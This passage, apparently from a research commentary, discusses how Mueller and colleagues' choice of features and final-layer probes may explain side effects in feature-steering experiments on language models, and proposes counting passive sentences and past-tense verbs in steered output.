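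The choice of feature may explain some of the side effects. Mueller and colleagues chose features by how well they detect a concept in the input, but they cite earlier work that found almost no overlap between such features and those that control the concept in the output. They also ran a version that chose features by gradients. The measurement is also uncertain, because the final-layer probes were trained on ordinary embeddings, and a feature at five times its usual maximum may produce embeddings unlike any of those. Counting passive sentences and past-tense verbs in text written by the steered models would show how many of the side effects reach the output.
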